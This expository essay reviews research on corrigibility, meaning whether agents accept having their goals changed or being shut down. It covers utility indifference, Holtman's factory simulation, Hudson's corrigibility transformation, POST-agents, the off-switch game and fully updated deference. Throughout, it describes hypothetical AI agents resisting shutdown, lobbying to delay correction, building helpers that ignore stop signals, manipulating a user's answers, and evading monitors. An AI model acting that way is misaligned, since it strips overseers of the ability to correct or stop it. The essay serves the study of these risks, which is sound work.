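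At 60, she runs a repair shop, most of her friends are careful with money, and she thinks of herself as someone who wastes nothing. She was once thrifty in order to be secure, but she now puts thrift ahead of security and refuses to pay for a new roof, although a leak could ruin her.

| Age | Savings if she had a secure income | What an outsider would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | £0 | her belief that she is at risk |
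| 35 | £400 at first, then less | her routine |
| 45 | £250 | her taste for thrift |
| 60 | £400 | her taste, work, friendships and view of herself |

A decision theorist could say that at 45 she has two terminal values, security and thrift, and that the £250 measures the second. This works only if the amount is fairly stable. It might be £350 when she has just seen her thrifty friends and nothing when she is on holiday with her grandchildren. It might also shrink over ten years of never needing the money, which would fit neither a purely instrumental value, which would have disappeared at once, nor a fixed terminal one, which would not have shrunk at all.

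Changing only her taste at 60 might not achieve much. Her friends and her work could bring the old taste back, or she could find herself running a shop she no longer saw the point of. tsvibt (2025) argues in *Ah Motiva 2* that a single human value is not one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. Someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, because the shared habits that made up the friendship have gone. The whole friendship could in principle regrow from that feeling, but in people this rarely happens. tsvibt limits this claim to human values as they are now, and allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking.

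### A mind with only instrumental goals

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, distinguish sharply between terminal and instrumental goals, then ask whether a mind needs terminal goals at all. They imagine an agent that cares only about baking one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the agent doesn't care if the oven melts. But if it has to fetch cocoa first, it must avoid wrecking the oven or smashing the eggs on the way. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with an unstated constraint to leave the agent's other subgoals achievable.

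The chef faces more constraints when the cake is one order in a busy restaurant. He doesn't know what customers will want tomorrow, so he avoids wasting anything that other dishes might need. Other chefs work there too, so he puts the eggs back where his colleagues will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish. A chef whose only terminal goal was this cake might take them all, but one who bakes it for the restaurant's sake keeps them available to the other chefs.

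Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI system whose goals are all of this accommodating kind, with no terminal goal. It would avoid interfering with the subgoals that most agents share, act predictably, and make its plans easy to inspect. They call such a system corrigible, using the word more broadly than usual. It usually means that a system has no incentive to prevent approved changes to its goals.

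Max Harms, an AI researcher who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, so the story gives no reason to respect anyone with different ends. He predicted that an agent devoted to generally useful things would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other agents' plans, and that anything the agent built would have to be easy for them to use. Harms found this helpful and suggested the agent might keep to small, reversible changes. Another commenter thought a planner would do better to put a price on eggs and counter space than to follow fixed rules about them.

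Such a mind might be very easy to redirect, just as a cook looking for cocoa stops when the customer cancels the cake. But the cook stops because he cares about the restaurant, and Harms objected that the example leaves out the restaurant's owner. Without an owner, it is unclear whose change of plan the agent should accept. Bostrom also counted goal preservation among the things that almost any agent finds useful, so an agent that protected generally useful subgoals could have a reason to protect its own goals too. Wentworth and Lorell offer their idea as a research direction and have not yet formally defined the constraints.

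### Whether reflection would sort the values out

Even if a mind's values start out tangled, thinking about them might make them more orderly. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is the utilitarian, who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. The process trades simplicity against preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. It can turn a terminal value into an instrumental one. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

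One commenter asked why anyone would do this. If a person terminally values X, Y and Z, and discovers a simpler value W that roughly covers them, she still has no reason to care about W except as a shortcut. He thought that people who drift from the old values to the new one have merely lost track of which was the shortcut. Ngo replied that the old values were never fully defined. They leave unclear what counts as lying, or what to do when honesty and kindness conflict, and a capable mind would try to fix that.

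In his reply, Ngo explains why a mind would clarify its values, but he doesn't show that it would end up with a single broad one. Someone who decides that planning a surprise party isn't really lying still values honesty for its own sake, but has made it more specific, as Richardson's father did with good fatherhood. Ngo acknowledges that the theory is very speculative. He also describes an opposite process, in which a broad value narrows. A machine that wants resources in general might end up wanting only money if money is the only resource in its training. He notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food, and he expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people.

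Coherence arguments, such as Omohundro's about driving in circles, give another reason to make preferences consistent. A dealer could charge Nora for every swap as she went round her three flats, so she has a reason to change one of her preferences, but the argument doesn't determine which. Reversing any one of the three would make her consistent, and each reversal would rank a different flat first.

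Opponents of coherence arguments add that a person with changeable, context-bound values would have to act against many of them to turn herself into an expected utility maximiser. Most people would refuse a pill that made them maximise one simple function, for much the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Defenders answer that people who refused the pill could still build a machine that maximises such a function, since a designer can always add a step that scores every plan by a fixed standard. This shows that such minds are possible, but not that ordinary learning tends to produce them.

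### Changing a mind piece by piece

An outsider who wanted Nora to be less thrifty at 60 could start by persuading her to repair the roof. Her fear of ruin already gives her a reason to do it, so he would only have to strengthen one of her concerns relative to another. He could then introduce her to more generous friends. She might become less thrifty around them but stay as thrifty as ever in the shop, so it would be hard to say whether or when she had lost her thrift.

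This also complicates the claim that she would lose by the change. A realistic agent evaluates the change with its current utility function. Nora's love of thrift counts against the new roof and her wish for security counts for it, but if Walasek and Brown are right, she may have no common scale for adding them up. She will still decide, and a decision theorist can read a trade-off into her choice, but she might have chosen differently on another day or with different people around her.

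A series of small changes could also succeed where an agent would resist a single large one. Suppose Nora will accept any suggestion to save £10 a month less than she thinks right, and then comes to think the lower amount is right. Forty such steps would take her from £400 to nothing. If she judged the whole series in advance by her current values, she would refuse the first step, as Gandhi would refuse the first of forty pills if he saw where they led. To protect itself this way, an agent has to foresee the series and have values stable enough that it reaches the same verdict each time.

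## Designing an agent that is indifferent to having its goals changed

Small steps would change Nora's values only if she didn't see where they led. Someone writing an agent's utility function from scratch could instead give the agent no reason to mind a change. This approach assumes that agents resist because of how their designers specified their goals. *The shutdown problem*, a post about machines that people may need to switch off, gives a practical reason to try it. Useful machines need things like web access and an understanding of the wider world, so giving them no motive to resist may be easier than making sure they never have the means, which would be difficult and costly.

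Simply adding penalties for resistance probably wouldn't work. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent that still had a reason to stop its programmers would look for ways of doing so that the penalties didn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They want an agent that never has the incentive to resist.

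They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions for its utility function:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
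2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

Shutdown is a crude form of correction, and the same mathematics applies when the button switches the agent to a new goal.

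### The correction term

The best-known way of trying to meet these conditions is utility indifference, which adds a correction term so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not its goal is changed. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) introduced it with the example of a guard holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Most agents would try to seize the detonator, but one that valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful betrayal would have no reason to. The designers don't know how much the AI values betrayal, so they can't set the two values equal by hand. Armstrong's correction instead calculates the amount from the AI's own utility function.

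Suppose that designers may change the paperclip agent's goal after the third day. It makes 10 paperclips a day for 10 days, so judged by its old goal, it expects 100 if they leave it alone and 30 if they change it. The correction is the difference:

correction = 100 − 30 = 70

The agent adds 70 to the score of any future in which the change happens, raising it from 30 to 100. Suppose the change has an even chance of happening, and the agent could prevent it by giving up 1 paperclip. Without the correction, doing nothing has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 and preventing the change scores 99, so the agent prevents it. With the correction, doing nothing has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, so the agent does nothing. This method requires no extra paperclips because the 70 exists only in the agent's score, whereas an outsider had to promise 90 real paperclips to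 get the agent's consent.

The correction has to be the right size. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give something up to prevent the change if the correction is too small, or to bring the change about if it is too large. With a correction of 80, the paperclip agent would prefer to be changed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

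A fixed amount would also go out of date. Suppose the agent finds a way to make 20 paperclips a day from the fourth day onwards. It now expects 30 + 140 = 170 if left alone, and a correction of 70 no longer makes up the difference. Soares and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on what the agent has done:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if someone presses it

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press and a] − E[U_S, given a press and a]

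Here U_N is the normal goal, U_S is the goal that takes over after a press, and a is the agent's action beforehand. Adding the expected value of U_N compensates the agent for what it would have achieved under its normal goal. Subtracting the expected value of U_S cancels what it expects to get from the new goal, so it has no reason to seek the change. If the new goal were collecting stamps and the agent expected to score 45, f would be 100 − 45 = 55. After the press, f is a constant that the agent can't affect, so it pursues the new goal.

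### What the indifferent agent neglects

This design makes every plan worth exactly what it would be worth if nobody pressed the button, so the agent plans as if nobody will press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, list this "effective disbelief", in which an agent acts as though some event could never happen, among the aims of such methods. But Soares and colleagues found that planning this way also produces two serious faults.

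One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to pass its obedience on. Suppose it is building machines to help it, and building one that obeys the button leaves it with 1 fewer paperclip than building one that ignores it. The agent will build the one that ignores the button. Adding a penalty of 1,000 to U_S for machines that keep running after a press wouldn't help, because the expected value of U_S would fall by 1,000 and f would rise by 1,000 to compensate. The same problem arises when the agent rewrites its own code. Armstrong thought that a self-improving agent would probably keep the correction if nothing made it a disadvantage, but warned that this was not guaranteed.

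The other fault is that the agent may press its own button after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent would be fully compensated for tails and the plan would score 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to causing damage whenever things went badly, so that its programmers would press the button.

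Armstrong's original version largely avoids this because he preferred to tie the switch to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, whose probability stays the same whatever happens beforehand. But designers usually want to change an agent's goal because of something they have learned about it. Soares and colleagues suggested the coin problem might go away if the agent considered what its actions would cause rather than what it could infer from an unpressed button. They thought the problem with successors would be harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself. They knew of no design that met all five conditions.

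### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, attributes part of the problem with successors to the model that Soares and colleagues used. Their agent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage or alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the function inside the world and studied a realistic agent, which scores its whole future by its current utility function. Because that function includes the correction term, the agent protects the term when it protects its goals. Goal preservation therefore helps keep this agent correctable, although it usually makes agents hard to correct.

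He simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars earn 1 throughout. If the agent doesn't interfere, the public presses the button after six steps. At any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later or an earlier press.

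Without a correction term, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it delayed the button press for the whole run. With the correction, it made petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, however much influence it had. Holtman also tried balancing the rewards by hand. At one level of influence, lobbying stopped when he raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

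The corrected agent still planned as if the press would not happen. In one run, it spent the last step before the press upgrading a petrol line it would never use. In another, it wouldn't give up one car to prevent a fault that later disabled its electric line. To deal with the fault, Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which an agent with the new goal could achieve very little. The penalty also stopped the agent from building a second petrol line that ignored stop signals, but it wouldn't rule out an unstoppable helper that made only petrol engines, since the new goal counts only finished cars. For such cases, he relied on his expectation that an advanced agent would want helpers it could redirect.

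An agent that protects its correction term can also have a reason to trade it away. Holtman imagined a visitor who offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent turned down 4 cars but accepted 6, and then went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its utility function, the agent required just over 5,000 cars. A penalty that large could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against things like meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, since the agent would have reason to give in to even an unlikely threat to its utility function.

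Holtman proves that his design meets the 2015 conditions in worlds without such hostile forces, although for helpers working on subgoals the claim also depends on what he expects of advanced agents. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman claims only that a related design "partially, and sometimes fully" suppresses the dangerous incentive. He says the design creates a kind of "bureaucratic blindness".

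### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a method for converting almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before its goals can be changed, rather than being compensated for the change.

The designers first let the agent refuse, without penalty, any update, meaning a change to its goal that comes through an approved channel. An agent that can do this has no reason to spend resources on any other defence, such as cutting the cable. This reduces its resistance to a single yes-or-no choice, and the designers can attach a reward to that choice.

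The design also makes the agent myopic, so that it scores only the immediate step. Its reward for an action is the value the old goal would give to that action and everything that followed if the agent refused all updates. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses. Myopia alone wouldn't be enough. If the reward were just the old goal's ordinary forecast, an action that blocked updates would still get a higher immediate reward, so the agent would take it.

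Finally, they add a small bonus for accepting updates:

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

Here Q is the value, under the old goal, of taking action a in situation s, and δ is the bonus. Suppose an update will reach the paperclip agent after the third day, the agent would make 5 fewer paperclips if it blocked the channel, and the bonus is 1.

| What the agent does | Score under old goal | Score under transformed goal |
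|---|---|---|
| Works, refuses updates | 100 | 100 |
| Works, accepts updates | 30 | 101 |
| Blocks channel, refuses updates | 95 | 95 |
| Blocks channel, accepts updates | 95 | 96 |

Under its old goal, the agent works and refuses the update. If the designers removed the option to refuse, it would block the channel, because blocking scores 95 and accepting scores 30. Under the transformed goal, it works normally and accepts the update. Myopia usually makes an agent bad at long projects, but this one can still plan ahead because its immediate reward includes a forecast of the long run.

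Hudson's main theorem shows that the transformed goal is corrigible, in the exact sense that promising the agent its goal would survive approved updates would never change which actions are best for it. The theorem also shows that, until someone requests an update, the agent does just as well by the old goal's standard as an agent that still has the old goal. This second result assumes, roughly, that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. People might break this assumption by treating the two agents differently, but Hudson expects them to cooperate more with the corrigible one.

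The theorem covers only what Hudson calls basic goals, which place no value on what goal the agent has. Counting paperclips is a basic goal, unlike the mother's wish to be someone who loves her son. Hudson's method removes the instrumental reasons for keeping a goal, and an agent with a basic goal has no other reasons to keep it.

Hudson extends the method to successors by adding a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible, large enough to outweigh any gain under the old goal. This assumes that the designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to others and suggests that, for now, it could cover just training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible.

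The method also requires that interfering lower the agent's score. If the paperclip agent could block the channel without losing any production, blocking it and leaving it alone would score the same. Holtman's design has this weakness too, because a tiny side benefit can decide what an agent does when it is indifferent to a change. His agent left the button alone if interfering with it reduced production by 1%, but would press or disable it if doing so raised production by 1%.

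### Tests in small worlds

Hudson trained simple neural networks to move around a grid. In one experiment, they had to reach a target by crossing tiles that could send shutdown requests, and they could detour to press a button that disabled the requests. Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. When the only active tile had a 90% chance of sending an approved request, the agents with transformed goals accepted shutdown in 92% of runs. Agents trained with the other methods, which included giving agents a small or large reward for shutting down, accepted it in at most 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse a request pressed the disabling button in 80% of runs. When no tiles were active, all the agents with transformed goals reached the target, so they had not learned to wait for requests.

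In the other experiment, agents collected fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit. Agents with transformed goals accepted 95% to 98% of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while agents with ordinary training accepted about 5%. Agents given a large reward for accepting took 96% of the updates when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to keep away from the supervised fruit.

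These results show that simple agents can learn the behaviour the theory predicts in worlds where the designers have specified every channel in advance. When Hudson described a transformed goal to language models in a prompt, the models tried far less often to evade a monitor that could shut them down, though a model can follow an instruction without having the goal it describes.

Even a perfectly corrigible agent could do a lot of damage before anyone requested an update to its goals. It would also accept an update that served a few people's private interests as readily as one that corrected a mistake. Hudson acknowledges both problems and thinks developers need to be careful about who controls the updates.

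### No preference between longer and shorter histories

Thornley had earlier proved a theorem, set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, that explains why indifference is so delicate. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what will happen after a press will reliably cause one. Utility indifference tries to avoid both behaviours by making the agent value the two prospects exactly equally.

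Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes leaving a gap in the agent's preferences instead. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a history of what the agent does and what happens to it. A paperclip agent of this kind would prefer making 30 paperclips in three days to making 25 in the same time, but would have no preference between making 30 in three days and 100 in ten.

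Having no preference between two futures is different from valuing them equally. If the agent were indifferent, an extra paperclip in one future would make it prefer that one. A POST-agent still has no preference when the three-day total goes up to 31, so its designers don't have to calculate a correction of exactly 70.

Suppose this agent could give up 5 paperclips to prevent a shutdown after the third day. It would then make 25 paperclips instead of 30 if its history lasted three days, and 95 instead of 100 if it lasted ten. Preventing the shutdown makes the agent worse off at each length and gains it only a better chance of the longer history. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to ignore those chances, so it wouldn't give up the paperclips.

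The proposal is about shutdown, which ends an agent's history. It covers goal changes only if we treat them as shutdowns too. Hudson suggests we can think of an update as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another, but people who believe an agent survives a change of values would not describe it that way.

Hudson also criticises the proposal for treating a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the agent is commanded to stop, and the command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. When the agent compares ten-day histories, it considers only cases in which the command fails, because otherwise it would not run for ten days. It may therefore prepare for days it will almost certainly not have, when it should be complying.

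Thorstad's main complaint in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is about performance. He discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid while choosing evenly between shorter and longer games. The agents did nearly as well as possible at both. But in one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent would extend the game, but the trained agent does so only about half the time, no matter how many coins it could gain.

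He compares such an agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way he would be better off if he hadn't paid his taxes. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely. A POST-agent similarly ignores how its actions affect the length of its history. This makes it safe to switch off, but also seems to give a paperclip machine no reason to oil itself so that it lasts the full ten days. Its designers could add a rule about oil, but they would also have to anticipate every other case like it.

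Thorstad doubts that this drawback is worth accepting, because he thinks resistance may be easier to avoid than Thornley's theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he tells it to. An agent that cared about respecting requests in this way wouldn't satisfy the assumption. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad replies that an agent would need this special training only if it were otherwise willing to ignore an urgent request and cause a catastrophe.

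### Whether the agent loses anything

Suppose the designers change the indifferent agent's goal after the third day. The world ends up with 30 paperclips instead of 100, and the correction term doesn't make any of the missing 70. Someone who valued only paperclips would call this a loss, but the agent considers the two futures equally good. It isn't making a mistake, because its current utility function is the number of paperclips plus the correction term.

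If the designers built the agent this way from the start, the correction is as much a part of its utility function as the paperclips are. There seems to be no basis, then, for saying that the agent really cares about paperclips and that the correction only stops it from noticing its loss. The combination is odd, but an agent's values can be odd and still be its own. Parfit's swimmer, who wants to swim tonight only if she still feels like it, has no reason to get rid of her desire when the weather turns bad, whereas the indifferent agent might press its own button after an unlucky coin toss.

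The reply is much stronger when the agent already exists and has ordinary values. Suppose a plain paperclip agent can prevent a change to its goal by giving up one paperclip, and so expects to make 99. Its designers offer to install the correction term. If it agrees, it will stop protecting its goal, and with an even chance of a change, it can expect to make only 65. By its current values, that is a loss of 34 paperclips, so it would resist the correction as it would any other change to its values. Designers therefore have to build in indifference before the agent can resist, and this doesn't give them a way to change the values of an agent that already objects.

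Hudson's agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, so a later update can't take any of that reward away, even though the reward reflected 100 paperclips and 70 of them will never exist. Thornley's agent has no preference between the shorter history and the longer one, so it has no basis for counting a shutdown as a loss, though it doesn't rank the two as equally good either.

If a mother's values worked like those of the indifferent agent, she would regard losing her love for her son as exactly as good as seeing him grow up happy. Her values would give her no reason to refuse if an outsider offered to make her indifferent to him. Most people would still think the change was very bad. Her son might suffer, and they would probably also think that her life had become worse in a way her utility function didn't reflect. Changing a machine's goal could likewise harm people who depend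 on it, even if the machine was indifferent to the change. Whether the change could also be bad for the machine depends on whether it has a well-being that its utility function leaves out.

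## Designing an agent that treats correction as information about its goals

The indifferent agent accepts a new goal because the change makes no difference to its score. Other researchers want to give an agent a positive reason to accept correction. Their agent has a fixed terminal value, such as giving its owner what she wants, but isn't sure what that involves. When she stops it, the agent learns something about what it already values. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes on this approach, compares the agent to a man who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what the friend needs. He acts on his best guess while trying to find out more about the friend's situation.

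### Learning what to value

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in 2011. As *Value learning* explains, he objected to simply training an agent to maximise a reward, because the reward can come apart from what its designers value. His agent instead considers every possible utility function, weighted by how likely it is to be the right one given what the agent has seen and done. It picks the action with the highest value on this formula:

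Value(a) = Σ P(h, given a) × [Σ P(U, given h) × U(h)]

The outer sum runs over possible histories h, and the inner sum runs over possible utility functions U.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can take someone's sandwich to her home or her workplace. Suppose delivery to the right place is worth 10, delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing, and each place is equally likely to be the right one. Flying straight to either one has an expected value of 5. If the drone can call her first to ask where she is, and calling subtracts 1, then calling has an expected value of 9, so the drone calls her before delivering.

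The formula has a weakness, because the agent's actions affect what evidence it will have. Suppose the drone can fly to her home more easily. If it treats any answer of "home" as making home the right place, it has a reason to talk her into giving that answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent have this kind of motive, and describes an indifferent agent that avoids it. The motive also disappears if the drone treats her answer purely as evidence of where she wants the sandwich, since an answer it had talked her into would give it no information about that.

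### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision by a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether she would like it. It can act immediately without asking her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off.

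Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges rightly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting gives the robot free information, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. If waiting meant only that lightning would stop the robot half the time, the robot would learn nothing. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

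People also make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is therefore better than acting only when e is less than 1 − p. In other words, she has to be less likely to misjudge the action than the robot would be to do harm by going ahead. If she errs one time in ten, the values are as follows:

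| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

Once the robot is certain, it can only do worse by asking a fallible person. Sometimes we would want it not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

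Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for its user. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the agent has learned enough

The person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, study its owner's past choices, and then judge the action with a 5% chance of error. That would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5, compared with 5 for waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time. Information about her values would still be useful to the robot, but it would no longer need her to be able to stop it.

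Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection with an agent that thinks one of three utility functions is correct. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. Suppose the agent could score 10 if it knew which was correct, but only 4 by compromising between the two. The humans know the answer but are less capable, so they would score 7 without the agent. Shutting down then looks better than compromising. But the agent could instead avoid the shutdown, watch the humans until it knows the answer, and score nearly 10. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist from the start.

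Designers might try to make the agent believe that it could never find out which function is right. Arbital replies that the agent defers only because it expects the humans to act differently depending on the answer, so it can learn the answer by watching them. If no evidence could ever identify the right function, the agent would average the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal. For example, an agent unsure whether its goal should be paperclips or staples could fill half the universe with each, which would probably score better on that average than anything humans would do.

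Defenders of the approach can answer that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs their correction. Arbital accepts this, but nobody yet knows how to specify an agent that would reliably learn the right thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, gives the example of an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, protests might persuade it to switch from red to blue, but it would never consider that people don't want the paperclips at all. So the approach is less safe when the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent starts with, which is when designers most need an off switch.

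### Mistakes in what the agent believes

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such agents treat a shutdown as evidence. It cites the researcher Ryan Carey for the view that it is a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when programmers make an error in the agent's account of what people might want. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework on which the off-switch game is based.)

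In his main example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which, and can advise the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the agent calculates the risky action's value as either 2 or 54. This faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value and makes the total negative however well the human plays.

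Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the harm is done. The faulty agent ignores the order. It is still uncertain and still learns from her, but nothing she can tell it would make stopping look better than carrying on, because it estimates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0.

If programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the agent ignores her. But if the faulty agent can find a route around the point where she could stop it, it will take it. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, but like Holtman's design, it failed when the detour brought the agent a small benefit.

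A trial period might not reveal the fault either. Carey describes an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It watches a human repeatedly choose the good action and, by its own records, predicts her choices perfectly. When it takes over, it always chooses the bad one.

The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume the agent's beliefs about the human's values are correct. Carey chose the error rates and payoffs himself, so his examples show that the failure is possible but not how common it would be. He concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the program contains mistakes. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, which is what utility indifference was meant to ensure.

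### When each side knows something different

Even an agent with correct beliefs may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original game, in which the human knows the value of the action and the robot has only a probability distribution over that value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks.

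In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the older version or the newer one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

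If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. She still approves on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

If she knew everything the assistant knew, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving her more information makes the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for it to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her one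 extra message can have a similar effect, although it can always defer without loss if it can tell her everything it has seen.

These examples assume a single decision, free human feedback and a payoff that both sides share. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In the file example, skipping the question is good for the user if the payoffs capture everything she cares about. But if she sees the assistant act without asking, she may not be able to tell whether it has information she lacks or a fault like the one Carey describes.

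### Learning about a goal and having it replaced

When an owner corrects an uncertain agent, its behaviour may change completely, so she may seem to have changed its terminal values. Whether she has depends on how the designers set up its learning. Suppose an agent can make 10 items a day for 10 days. At the end of the first day, its designers will decide whether they want paperclips or stamps, and each is equally likely.

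The agent's designers could start it with the goal of making paperclips and replace that goal if they decide they want stamps. A realistic agent would resist this as it would any other 50% chance of losing its goal, and would give up as many as 45 of its 100 paperclips to avoid learning. Everitt and colleagues credit this problem to the AI researcher Nate Soares, whose *The Value Learning Problem* discusses how to build systems that learn what to value.

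The designers could instead give the agent one permanent goal: to make whichever item they turn out to want. If it never finds out which they want, it can expect 50 of its 100 items to be the right kind. If it finds out after the first day, it can expect 95, with 5 from the first day and 90 from the days after. This agent would give up as many as 45 items to find out.

Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* describes a goal with the same structure. An agent assigns eating cake a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he didn't, so it has a reason to study history. What it reads may change the utility it expects from eating cake, but its utility function stays the same.

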